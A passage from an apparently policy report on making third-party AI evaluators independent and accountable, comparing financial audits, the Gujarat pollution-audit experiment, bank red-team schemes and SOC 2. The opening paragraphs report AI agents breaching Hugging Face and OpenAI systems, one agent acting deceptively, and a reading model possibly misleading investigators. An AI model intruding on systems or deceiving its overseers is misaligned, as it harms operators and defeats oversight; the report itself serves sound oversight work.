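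OpenAI also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, when the agents lost access to Hugging Face. The agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis, and that advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings. METR's involvement is not an endorsement of the report, because METR did not see it before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

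OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR questioned how OpenAI had assembled them, and OpenAI eventually provided 1,196 transcripts selected with a simpler and broader search. METR then drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. If 5 per cent of all messages had come from missing transcripts, the sample would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such message (1 − 0.95^100). METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. Evaluators who depend on a developer for records can often check for gaps by comparing two sets of records that should describe the same events.

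OpenAI's credits made the analysis possible but also shaped it. The three investigators had six days to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, in one case failing to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. If the investigators had been given money instead of credits, and permission to use another company's model on the transcripts, they could have had that model repeat part of the analysis.

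OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR also changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. Although METR had turned down OpenAI's money, it admits in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with developers, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

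### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Financial auditors have had similar conflicts of interest for much longer. Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed its aggressive accounting, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the company as a client.

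Enron provided well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion, so the firm could easily have survived losing the client. The partner in charge of the audit and his Houston office had much more to lose. A limit on the share of an auditing firm's revenue that may come from one client would therefore not have addressed their dependence on Enron.

Enron also had some influence over who checked its accounts. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's internal experts on accounting standards, objected to several of Enron's practices. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from decisions about the company. OpenAI's power to approve the members of some assessors' teams creates a similar risk, because a developer could exclude a persistent critic without changing the firm's fee.

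Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It bars auditors of listed companies from selling those companies bookkeeping, internal auditing, the design of financial computer systems and several other services. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step aside after five years. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. This cooling-off period is short, and it would not have affected Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had left Andersen about a decade before the collapse.

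The Act also gave a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, the power to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The company still pays, and Congress left it free to keep the same firm indefinitely as long as the partners change. (It also created a board to inspect audit firms.)

Researchers disagreed about how much harm the extra fees did. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. This evidence doesn't show that a ban on consulting would have saved Enron's investors, but the ban is still sensible because Congress could remove the temptation without making audits less expert.

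An AI evaluator could face the same conflict if it sold a developer tools to fix the weaknesses it found and later tested whether those tools worked. Developers could also copy the rule on who hires the auditor. thezvi urges Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to use its power to request an outside review for the next Risk Report. If the trust also chose the reviewer, Anthropic's managers would no longer select who reviews their work.

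### The Gujarat experiment

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies still pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or directly pays its auditor. The study took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state's regulator.

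The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years from 2009, the researchers and the regulator put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
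3. Independent technical staff revisited a random 20 per cent of the audited plants and repeated the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. An implausible number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

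Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules but continued to understate pollution at plants that paid them directly. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, because the same auditors could measure correctly when it was in their interest.

The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

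Back-checks can deter cheating even when they are fairly rare. With 20 per cent of reports checked, an auditor who falsifies five has a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them will be checked (1 − 0.8^5). But the experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it can't show how much back-checks, random assignment and central payment each contributed to the improvement. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audit system.

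### What carries over when few firms are qualified

In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety assessments. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. These organisations also specialise, so randomly assigning a biology team to test for deceptive behaviour would waste time.

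Random assignment can still work within a speciality that has two or three qualified evaluators, but not if it has only one. A developer would often get the same evaluator twice, but the evaluator couldn't improve its chances of being drawn by writing a more favourable report. This protection disappears if the developer can reject names freely, because it could reject the toughest evaluator before every draw. Developers will sometimes have good reasons to object, for example when an evaluator's staff also work closely with a competitor. They could give those reasons to a neutral body, which would decide whether to draw again.

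Central payment is easier to copy because it works even with a single evaluator. Developers could pay into a common fund that covers salaries and computing, and evaluators could then use whichever models suited the job. METR's experience shows that this would leave a large problem unsolved, because an evaluator with a grant still needs the developer to open its records, whereas a Gujarati auditor with a letter of assignment from the regulator could expect the factory to let it in.

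Back-checks could work for some parts of an evaluation. A second team could reread a random sample of transcripts, repeat a capability test or recount a survey, and this would probably have caught the miscounted answer in Anthropic's report. Other findings are harder to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original test, which are often hard to obtain. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face breach, so even METR's first team couldn't query it. Back-checks could show that an evaluator had misreported a result, but no instrument measures whether the risk of a catastrophe is "very low", so two competent teams might read the same results and still disagree about the risk. This would also make it hard to pay evaluators for accuracy.

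The factories also cut their pollution because a regulator read the reports and could act on them. An equally truthful, critical report on a frontier model may go first to the model's developer, which can decide to do nothing.

### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues would apply many financial auditing rules to AI. They want auditors to keep assurance work separate from consulting, disclose their financial ties in public registers, and observe cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and developers in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the missing evidence against it. They also suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, citing evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve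 results.

Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client are difficult to apply in a small field. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, and suggest that evaluators could also work for other AI companies. Andersen's experience with Enron is a reason to apply any limit to the people who lead an audit as well as to the firm.

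The paper describes payment that doesn't depend on the result as essential but not sufficient, and calls for progress on other ways of paying evaluators by the end of 2026. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that rely on the AI models, or a levy on the industry. The paper describes insurers as particularly promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. That argument is strong for ordinary losses but weaker for a catastrophe, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit or its own bankruptcy, so it gains little from accurately estimating harm beyond that point. The paper doesn't recommend a particular payment model and says that evidence on the alternatives is limited.

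The main objection to stricter rules is that more independent evaluators may know less. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model recently worked for a developer, and many still hold its shares, which they may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private. Anthropic's rule excludes evaluators who hold equity in the company. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders only from leading an audit and would require everyone else to disclose their holdings. They would also let recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors, although they concede that the lead auditor could then lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work.

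Rotating evaluators has a similar drawback. When METR examined Anthropic's Risk Report, it drew on non-public material from an earlier review, which a new evaluator would not have had. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) studied American companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors were more likely to have missed the danger in their early years with a client. Rotating only the lead person, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for audits, keeps most of the firm's knowledge while ending the closest relationship.

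A developer can also refuse to work with an evaluator it finds too distant or too critical, so an evaluator that insists on every kind of independence today might end up testing only public models. Brundage and colleagues recognise that evaluators may soften their conclusions to protect their access. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure.

The objection that stricter independence would leave evaluators with less expertise applies much less to publication. A developer can give up its veto over what evaluators publish without making them less expert, and it can still redact real secrets as long as the evaluator may say whether the redactions matter. Disclosing payment, credits, the limits of the evidence and who approved the team doesn't reduce expertise either. Evaluators could reasonably demand these terms first, and accept former employees and repeat engagements while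 few people are qualified.

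## Accreditation and inspection of testers and auditors

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still be bad at testing. Customers often can't tell, because when an evaluator finds no problems, a careless report looks much like a careful one. Other industries have overseers who check testers, with powers that range from keeping a list of testers to banning people from the profession.

### Accreditation, registration, inspection and sanction

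Accreditation takes place before a firm begins work. A supervising body examines the firm's staff, equipment and procedures and decides whether the firm is competent to do a given kind of work. This can reveal missing skills or a conflict of interest, but not whether a competent firm will later skimp on its work.

Registration puts a firm on an official list, usually with some facts about its owners and clients. It may not involve any judgement of the firm's competence, but a regulator can use the list to find whom to question after an accident. For example, Irregular declined to say whether its open connection had affected other clients. With a confidential register of Irregular's customers, a regulator could have asked them directly.

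An inspector picks some of a firm's finished jobs, reads the files and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This can expose a skipped test or a copied result, but only in the jobs picked, and usually after somebody has relied on the conclusions.

Sanctions such as a fine, a public reprimand or the loss of accreditation give firms a reason to care about the other checks, though they do not detect violations themselves.

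Irregular would probably have passed an accreditation review in early 2026, but an inspector who tested its network could have found the open connection.

A firm can also be registered and inspected and still do bad work for years. In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised BF Borgers, a Colorado accounting firm, after finding that it had ignored auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings. Staff had copied old working papers and changed the dates. The official board that oversees auditors had registered BF Borgers and inspected its audits, but hundreds of companies had used the firm by the time the SEC barred it from the business.

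### How other industries check their testers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the big card networks founded in 2006, supervises the firms that check how shops and payment processors protect card data. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. CBEST and TIBER-EU are British and European schemes in which hired attackers try to break into banks' computer systems.

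| Scheme | Who admits firms | Who inspects the work | What happens on failure | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | The board registers them; US states license the accountants | The board's own staff | Time to repair weak procedures; fines, bans or loss of registration for violations | A report on each inspected firm, without clients' names |
| Payment cards | The council, which also trains and examines individual assessors | The council's quality team, from samples of reports | A period of supervised improvement, then loss of status | A list of assessors and their status |
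| FedRAMP | An outside accreditation body, A2LA; FedRAMP then recognises the firm | A2LA reviews the firm; government staff read its assessments | Corrective steps, then loss of recognition | Lists of recognised assessors and approved services |
| CBEST | CREST, a membership body for security-testing firms | The bank's regulators follow each test | The bank may have to do more work; CREST can discipline the tester | Yearly lessons, without banks' names |
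| TIBER-EU | The bank, using common European criteria | The authority's test managers follow each test | The authority can refuse to recognise the test | Usually nothing about a particular test |

In the payment card, FedRAMP and bank schemes, the company being examined normally chooses and pays the tester. Accreditation limits that choice to firms that a third party considers competent, but the tester is still under commercial pressure to please the company.

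The card scheme also shows how little a certificate can be worth after a breach. An assessor judged Heartland Payment Systems, an American processor, compliant in 2008. In January 2009, Heartland disclosed that attackers had stolen card data, a theft later estimated to involve about 130 million cards. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies, and a senior Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may have been true, since a company can change its systems the day after an assessment. But if every breach counts as proof of a later lapse, a breach can never show that the assessment was wrong. An inspector needs the assessor's original evidence to tell a bad assessment from a good one that went out of date.

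In FedRAMP, one body judges whether an assessment firm is competent, and separate officials use the firm's assessments. Those officials read assessments from many firms, so they can notice when one firm finds suspiciously few problems. Since 2025 the programme has been moving towards automated evidence that providers update continuously, partly because an annual assessment quickly becomes outdated when a cloud service changes every week, a problem that also applies to frontier models.

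### Attacking a bank under supervision

CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, and TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank published in 2018, are frameworks for testing financial firms with simulated cyberattacks. They are the closest existing match to red-teaming a live AI system. Testers attack systems that customers are using at the time, so a tester's mistake can do real damage.

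1. The bank appoints a small control group. Hardly anyone else knows about the test, including the staff who defend the network.
2. A threat-intelligence firm studies who would want to attack this bank and how, and writes realistic scenarios.
3. The red team attacks, following the scenarios. The control group can halt the test at any time. If the attackers get stuck, it can also give them a login so that they spend their time on the next layer of defence.
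4. The attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank agrees on repairs with its supervisor.

Officials follow the test throughout. They can object if the bank leaves out its weakest systems, and over several years they see many testers at work. Evaluations of frontier models rarely have such an observer. A government evaluator like the AI Security Institute could observe when a private firm runs a dangerous cyber test, although it would need staff to do so. After its own incident in July, the institute may also need an observer for its tests.

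European rules that took effect in 2025 for the largest financial firms also set standards for testers. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other members with two years each. The testing firm must supply five references and carry professional indemnity insurance. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, whereas evaluators of frontier models have sometimes had less than a week.

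TIBER-EU also lists things testers must not do, such as blackmailing or bribing employees or modifying data in an uncontrolled way. Human testers can lose their careers for ignoring the list. That threat doesn't apply to an AI agent, so whoever runs the agent has to be responsible for making sure it follows the list.

CBEST relies partly on exams, which can leak. In 2020, someone posted notes on CREST's penetration-testing exams online, and the security firm NCC Group admitted that some of its training material was among them. CREST suspended the affected exams while it investigated. CBEST also involves watching people work, which is harder to cheat.

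### What the accounting board looks for

Among the schemes in the table, the PCAOB does the most thorough inspections and publishes the most about them. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), it must annually inspect firms that audit at least 100 listed companies, and inspect other firms at least once every three years. It issues more than 150 reports a year. Accounting Today reported that one year's inspections covered over 200 firms and more than 880 audits.

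The most widely cited number is the share of inspected audits with what the board calls a Part I.A deficiency, which means the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed it. The client's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. METR made the same distinction when it rejected Anthropic's evidence on automated research but accepted the conclusion.

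Inspectors also examine a firm's quality control, which is how it trains, supervises and checks its own people. The law keeps their criticisms of quality control secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG. In March the PCAOB (2026) published such criticisms of a firm that had missed the deadline. Delayed publication gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it also leaves clients unaware for a year of a weakness that may affect their own audit. An AI inspector might need a similar delay for a security flaw. A delay would be harder to justify for an evaluator whose tests don't measure what it claims, because people may be using the results to decide on a release.

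There is reasonable evidence that inspections improve audits. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses at their clients than auditors in those countries.

### From 26 per cent to 8

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had deficiencies in 26 per cent of their inspected audits in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent to 28 and then to 5. The other 2025 rates were 5 per cent for Deloitte, 9 for PwC and 13 for KPMG (Ho and Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

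*PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' industry body, treats the decline as meaningful progress. Some of it probably is, since the improvement began under the previous board. The PCAOB reported that the rate for all inspected firms also fell in 2024, from 46 per cent to 39 per cent.

The post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog questions whether the drop in the rate in 2025 reflects better work. It puts the odds of such a drop arising by chance at 1 in 14,000, which all but rules out chance if inspectors chose audits the same way in both years. But the board picks many audits because they look risky, so picking safer ones would lower the rate even if nobody's work had improved.

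The dates of the reports are also odd. The board gave all four reports the same date in 2025, but in 2026 it spread them over nine weeks, and EY's came last. Firms get 30 days to contest a draft, and CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests, while calling this speculation, that the board removed findings after some firms objected. The law keeps drafts and objections secret, so outsiders can't compare what inspectors wrote with what the board published. A client's audit committee can ask its own auditor for both versions.

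Inspectors still find faults elsewhere. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found problems in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent the year before. This makes a general collapse in inspection standards less likely, but the suspected leniency is towards the largest firms, and brokers' auditors are often small.

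### Who controls the board

The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002 and the SEC oversees. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate dropped that provision. The board therefore still has its legal powers to register, inspect and discipline auditors.

The SEC has since replaced every board member but one. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019 (SEC, 2026). The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). In June the board proposed to drop a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

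Sanctions fell much faster than the budget. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 33 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025. The board completed 28 of them before its chair left in July and five afterwards. It imposed $17.3 million of the year's $17.6 million in fines before the chair's departure.

The SEC is hiring for its own group to pursue auditors. It may be the stronger enforcer in some cases, because the PCAOB must keep its proceedings secret until they end. The SEC's chief accountant said in March that this secrecy leads firms to drag out their cases, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). Accountants have also challenged the board's disciplinary powers in court. NCLA's *John Doe v. PCAOB Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a filing by the legal group representing them, argues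 that people who face fines of more than $1 million and expulsion from their profession are entitled to a jury. If that argument succeeded, the board could continue inspections but would find it much harder to punish anyone.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for frontier AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The PCAOB's last two years show a risk in this design. Its inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect for work, but they depend on an agency that sets their budget and picks their board. A fixed levy and staggered board terms would help an AI inspectorate a little. Publishing the number of findings the board removes from each draft would help more, because outsiders could see any change in leniency.

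### How to read a SOC 2 report

A developer that hires a contractor usually gets an attestation report rather than an inspector's findings. The best-known kind in the United States is SOC 2, in which an accountant examines how a company protects the data it holds for customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards.

Suppose Brook, the evaluator from the earlier examples, sends Halden a SOC 2 report before receiving a model. Halden should check the report's scope first, because Brook decides which systems the accountant examines and which subjects the report covers. Every report covers security, and Brook can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether systems process data correctly. An accurate report may cover only Brook's office network and leave out the sealed network where Brook runs models.

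The dates a report covers matter as much. A Type 1 report assesses whether controls were well designed on a single day, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. If the period in Brook's report ended in March and Halden delivers the model in September, the report does not cover the six months before delivery.

The report then lists exceptions, the cases where a control failed. An accountant can find a few exceptions and still give a favourable opinion, so Halden has to read the list. An exception may be trivial, such as a missing approval for a marketing tool, or serious, such as a missing approval for the account that runs Halden's model. The accountant also tests only a sample. If 5 per cent of Brook's access approvals were missing, an accountant who checked 25 would have a 28 per cent chance of missing all of them (0.95^25).

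Finally, Brook's SOC 2 report may carve out its suppliers, meaning that it leaves out their controls. If Brook's machines run in Corvane's cloud, Halden would then need a second report from Corvane. SOC 2 reports also list things the customer must do, such as telling Brook when a Halden employee no longer needs access.

A SOC 2 report could have revealed Irregular's open connection only if it had covered the test environments and the accountant had checked that they were isolated. It would never show whether Irregular's exercises measured hacking ability well.

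The PCAOB doesn't inspect this work. State boards license the accountants. According to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), firms in its programme get a peer review every three years, in which another accountant examines a selection of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes software vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours and refer customers to small accounting firms. Some marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. A three-year interval suits a firm that does a few dozen examinations a year, but a firm that signed 1,000 reports a year would sign 3,000 between reviews.

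### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that collects evidence for SOC 2 and similar reports. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the company of selling its customers the appearance of compliance (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes the company's denial and notes that hundreds of companies could be relying on worthless reports if the accusations are true.

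| Allegation | Delve's answer | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve fabricated evidence that customers had security controls | The material consisted of standard templates | The customers' own system records from the same dates |
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions for them | Independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions | The auditors' working papers and the edit history of the reports |
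| Its "US-based" auditors were really Indian firms that approved anything | It later dropped audit firms it considered substandard | Licences, and records of who did the testing |

One of the founders, Karun Kaushik, said that the posts relied on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context, according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper at MIT. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with the company. By early April, Delve was offering customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and Kaushik wrote that it had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. (Observatorio Global UDLAP summarises TechCrunch's report of this.)

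Kaushik admitted to poor quality, which is not an admission of fraud. No court, regulator or state accountancy board appears to have ruled on the allegations.

Delve is right that a software company can't sign a SOC 2 opinion. But if the auditors were responsible, they either did the testing or signed without doing it, and their working papers should show which. An inspector could answer this sort of question in a few days. An anonymous writer with screenshots can't answer it conclusively, and neither can a customer who has only the finished report.

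The case matters to AI developers because LiteLLM, the open-source tool where the Mercor breach began, had reportedly relied on Delve's certificates. Even a flawless report might not have prevented that attack, since SOC 2 compliance doesn't guarantee that a system can't be breached. But a false report does harm by leading customers to stop checking a vendor's security themselves.

Customers can do some of the inspection themselves. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that template reports are easy to recognise because any five of them are identical apart from the client's logo. A developer with 20 labelling vendors could compare their reports. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* adds that readers should be suspicious if dozens of companies all report zero incidents.

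The accounting profession has started to respond. The AICPA has issued guidance to peer reviewers on SOC 2 and planned to expand its checks on their work from June 2026, according to the compliance firm CertPro. It is also considering a "SOC Quality Center" whose members could display a badge. Because the market already has many badges, this one would help only if the centre reads members' files.

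### How much assurance an AI audit gives

A SOC 2 report at least identifies the type of examination performed. AI evaluations have had no such common labels, so a two-week test and a six-month investigation may both appear as "external testing". The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January would indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Basis of the audit | What it could catch | What it could miss |
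|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system; limited documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the internals; training logs; interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs |
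| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full view of all models; constant monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

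The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper says. It expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026, and the higher levels perhaps in 2027 with heavy investment.

The levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, where an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from correct findings about the part it examined. Suppose Brook spends a month on Halden's public chatbot and correctly reports that its safeguards work, while Halden's engineers use a stronger model with no safeguards to write code. A reader who takes the report as a verdict on Halden will be badly misled. With an AAL-1 label, the reader would at least know that Brook had examined one system and mostly relied on Halden's own statements about the rest.

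An audit's AAL is little evidence of whether the auditor did it well. The paper would require accredited firms from AAL-2 upwards, and at AAL-3 an oversight body could inspect the audit. Inspection would already be useful at AAL-1, where audits rely most on the company's word. Reading the files of a three-week evaluation also takes much less work than doing a multi-year audit. The paper separately recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for checks on audit quality now.

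### Checking a test after the model has gone

Inspectors would often arrive too late to repeat an AI evaluation, because developers update a model's filters, instructions and tools without changing its name, and they withdraw old versions. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

Accounting inspectors don't normally repeat an audit. They read the audit firm's working papers. American rules require the firm to keep these for seven years and to make them clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to follow. An evaluator of AI models could likewise keep the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools the model could use, the complete transcripts and the scoring rules.

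With such a file, an inspector can rescore a random sample of transcripts, look for runs that the evaluator left out, recalculate the averages, and check that a result supports each sentence of the conclusion, all without access to the model. These checks would catch invented results, careless scoring and exaggerated claims. They won't reveal whether better prompts would have brought out a dangerous ability, because trying new prompts requires access to the model.

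Repeating a test requires the model that was tested. If the developer has kept a sealed copy, the inspector can run the test again, but should expect a different score. Suppose Brook reported that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks. If the model's true success rate is 30 per cent, two honestly run sets of 40 attempts will differ by eight successes or fewer about 95 per cent of the time. An inspector who gets 18 therefore has no reason to accuse Brook of anything. Testing the model's successor instead would provide almost no information about Brook.

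Keeping full transcripts is risky because some contain working attacks or ways around a safeguard. Brook could leave the files on Halden's servers, but then Halden would hold the evidence an inspector needs. A hash of the files, recorded with the inspector on the day the test ends, would reveal any later change. It wouldn't stop Halden from deleting the files, so the inspector would also need to treat missing files as a failure.

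### Early schemes for AI evaluators

Nobody yet accredits evaluators of frontier models the way CREST accredits security testers for banks. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. Such a certificate shows that a company has policies and follows them, and a firm could qualify to issue one even if nobody there can test a model for biological-weapons knowledge.

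The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are piloting a certification for AI systems and agents, which the AICPA expects to launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. It too certifies products rather than evaluators. There is already a market for quick and easy SOC 2 reports, and the sponsors will have to keep a similar one from developing for AI certificates.

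Evaluators have begun to organise through the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, covers access, independence and transparency. These are mostly terms for an evaluator to agree with a developer, and an evaluator that does poor work could obtain all of them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) propose in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that national authorities, such as the government AI institutes, accredit evaluators. An institute that also tests models would then be judging its own competitors and partners, so it would need to separate accreditation from testing.

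### The case against accrediting too early

It is reasonable to fear that accreditation could protect established firms and make today's immature methods compulsory. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the value of the American stock market, and the rules that followed Enron did not reduce their dominance. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008. Those that left had tended to do worse work, so investors may have lost little.

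Accreditation would burden a small evaluator far more than a large accounting firm. Two full-time employees handling the paperwork would make up 10 to 13 per cent of Apollo Research's staff. Europe's rule that bank testers need five references is manageable for a new security firm because it can start with ordinary corporate clients. A new evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, so it might never collect five references.

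AISI's incident is good evidence that accreditation could keep outdated methods in place, because AISI's practice on internet access had suited weaker models. If an accreditor had written that practice into a checklist in 2024, AISI would still have passed in July 2026.

Tlaie and Farrell reply that waiting also has a downside, because whatever firms do in the meantime becomes the norm and is then hard to change. They would start with the most capable models and the highest stakes. The market for evaluations also supports their argument, since Irregular became the shared supplier of four developers without any accreditation scheme to protect it.

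Tlaie and Farrell have the better argument as long as an accreditor leaves the scientific methods open. Nobody knows the best way to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, so an accreditor shouldn't prescribe one. It is much clearer that an evaluator should check that its network is sealed, keep its transcripts, protect reduced-safeguard models and say what it didn't test. An accreditor could require those things now and have each requirement expire after a year unless somebody defends it again. New firms could get provisional status without references if they let an inspector read the complete files of their first few jobs.

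## Contract terms and audit rights

Until somebody accredits evaluators, a developer that wants a sealed network or complete records has to require them by contract. A contract can specify what a contractor must do, what the developer may check and what each side loses by failing. But it normally binds only the firms that sign it, and outsiders rarely get to read it. Robinson (2026), who writes for lawyers working with electronic evidence, notes that the terms between developers and their evaluators are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which firm had promised to keep Irregular's test network offline.

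The public material consists of a few agreements and some lists of recommended terms. One list is in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British defence think tank RUSI. According to the report, developers decide on access case by case, without a shared standard. It makes the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for every contractual safeguard. Joint responsibility makes sense for negotiating a clause but not for carrying it out, because each firm can assume the other has done the work. A contract should name one firm to perform each duty and the other to check it.

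### The clauses and how a breach comes to light

Suppose Halden lends Brook a reduced-safeguard model for a cyber evaluation.

| Clause | Breach it addresses | How someone would discover the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use and scope | Brook uses the model for other work, or Halden changes the model mid-test | Halden's access logs; control questions that Brook repeats |
| Security baseline | Brook keeps material on weak systems | An inspection or attestation report |
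| Proof of containment | Brook starts with an open network | Halden receives no test result, or a bad one |
| Logging | Brook can't reconstruct a run | Halden asks for the records of a few random runs |
| Incident notice | Brook hides or delays bad news | Comparing Brook's first internal alert with its notice |
| Subcontractors | Brook passes material to an unapproved firm | Account lists and invoices; often only that firm's own leak |
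| Return or deletion | Brook keeps copies | An inspection or a leak; often never |
| Publication | Brook reveals a secret, or Halden blocks criticism | The secret appears; an announced report doesn't |
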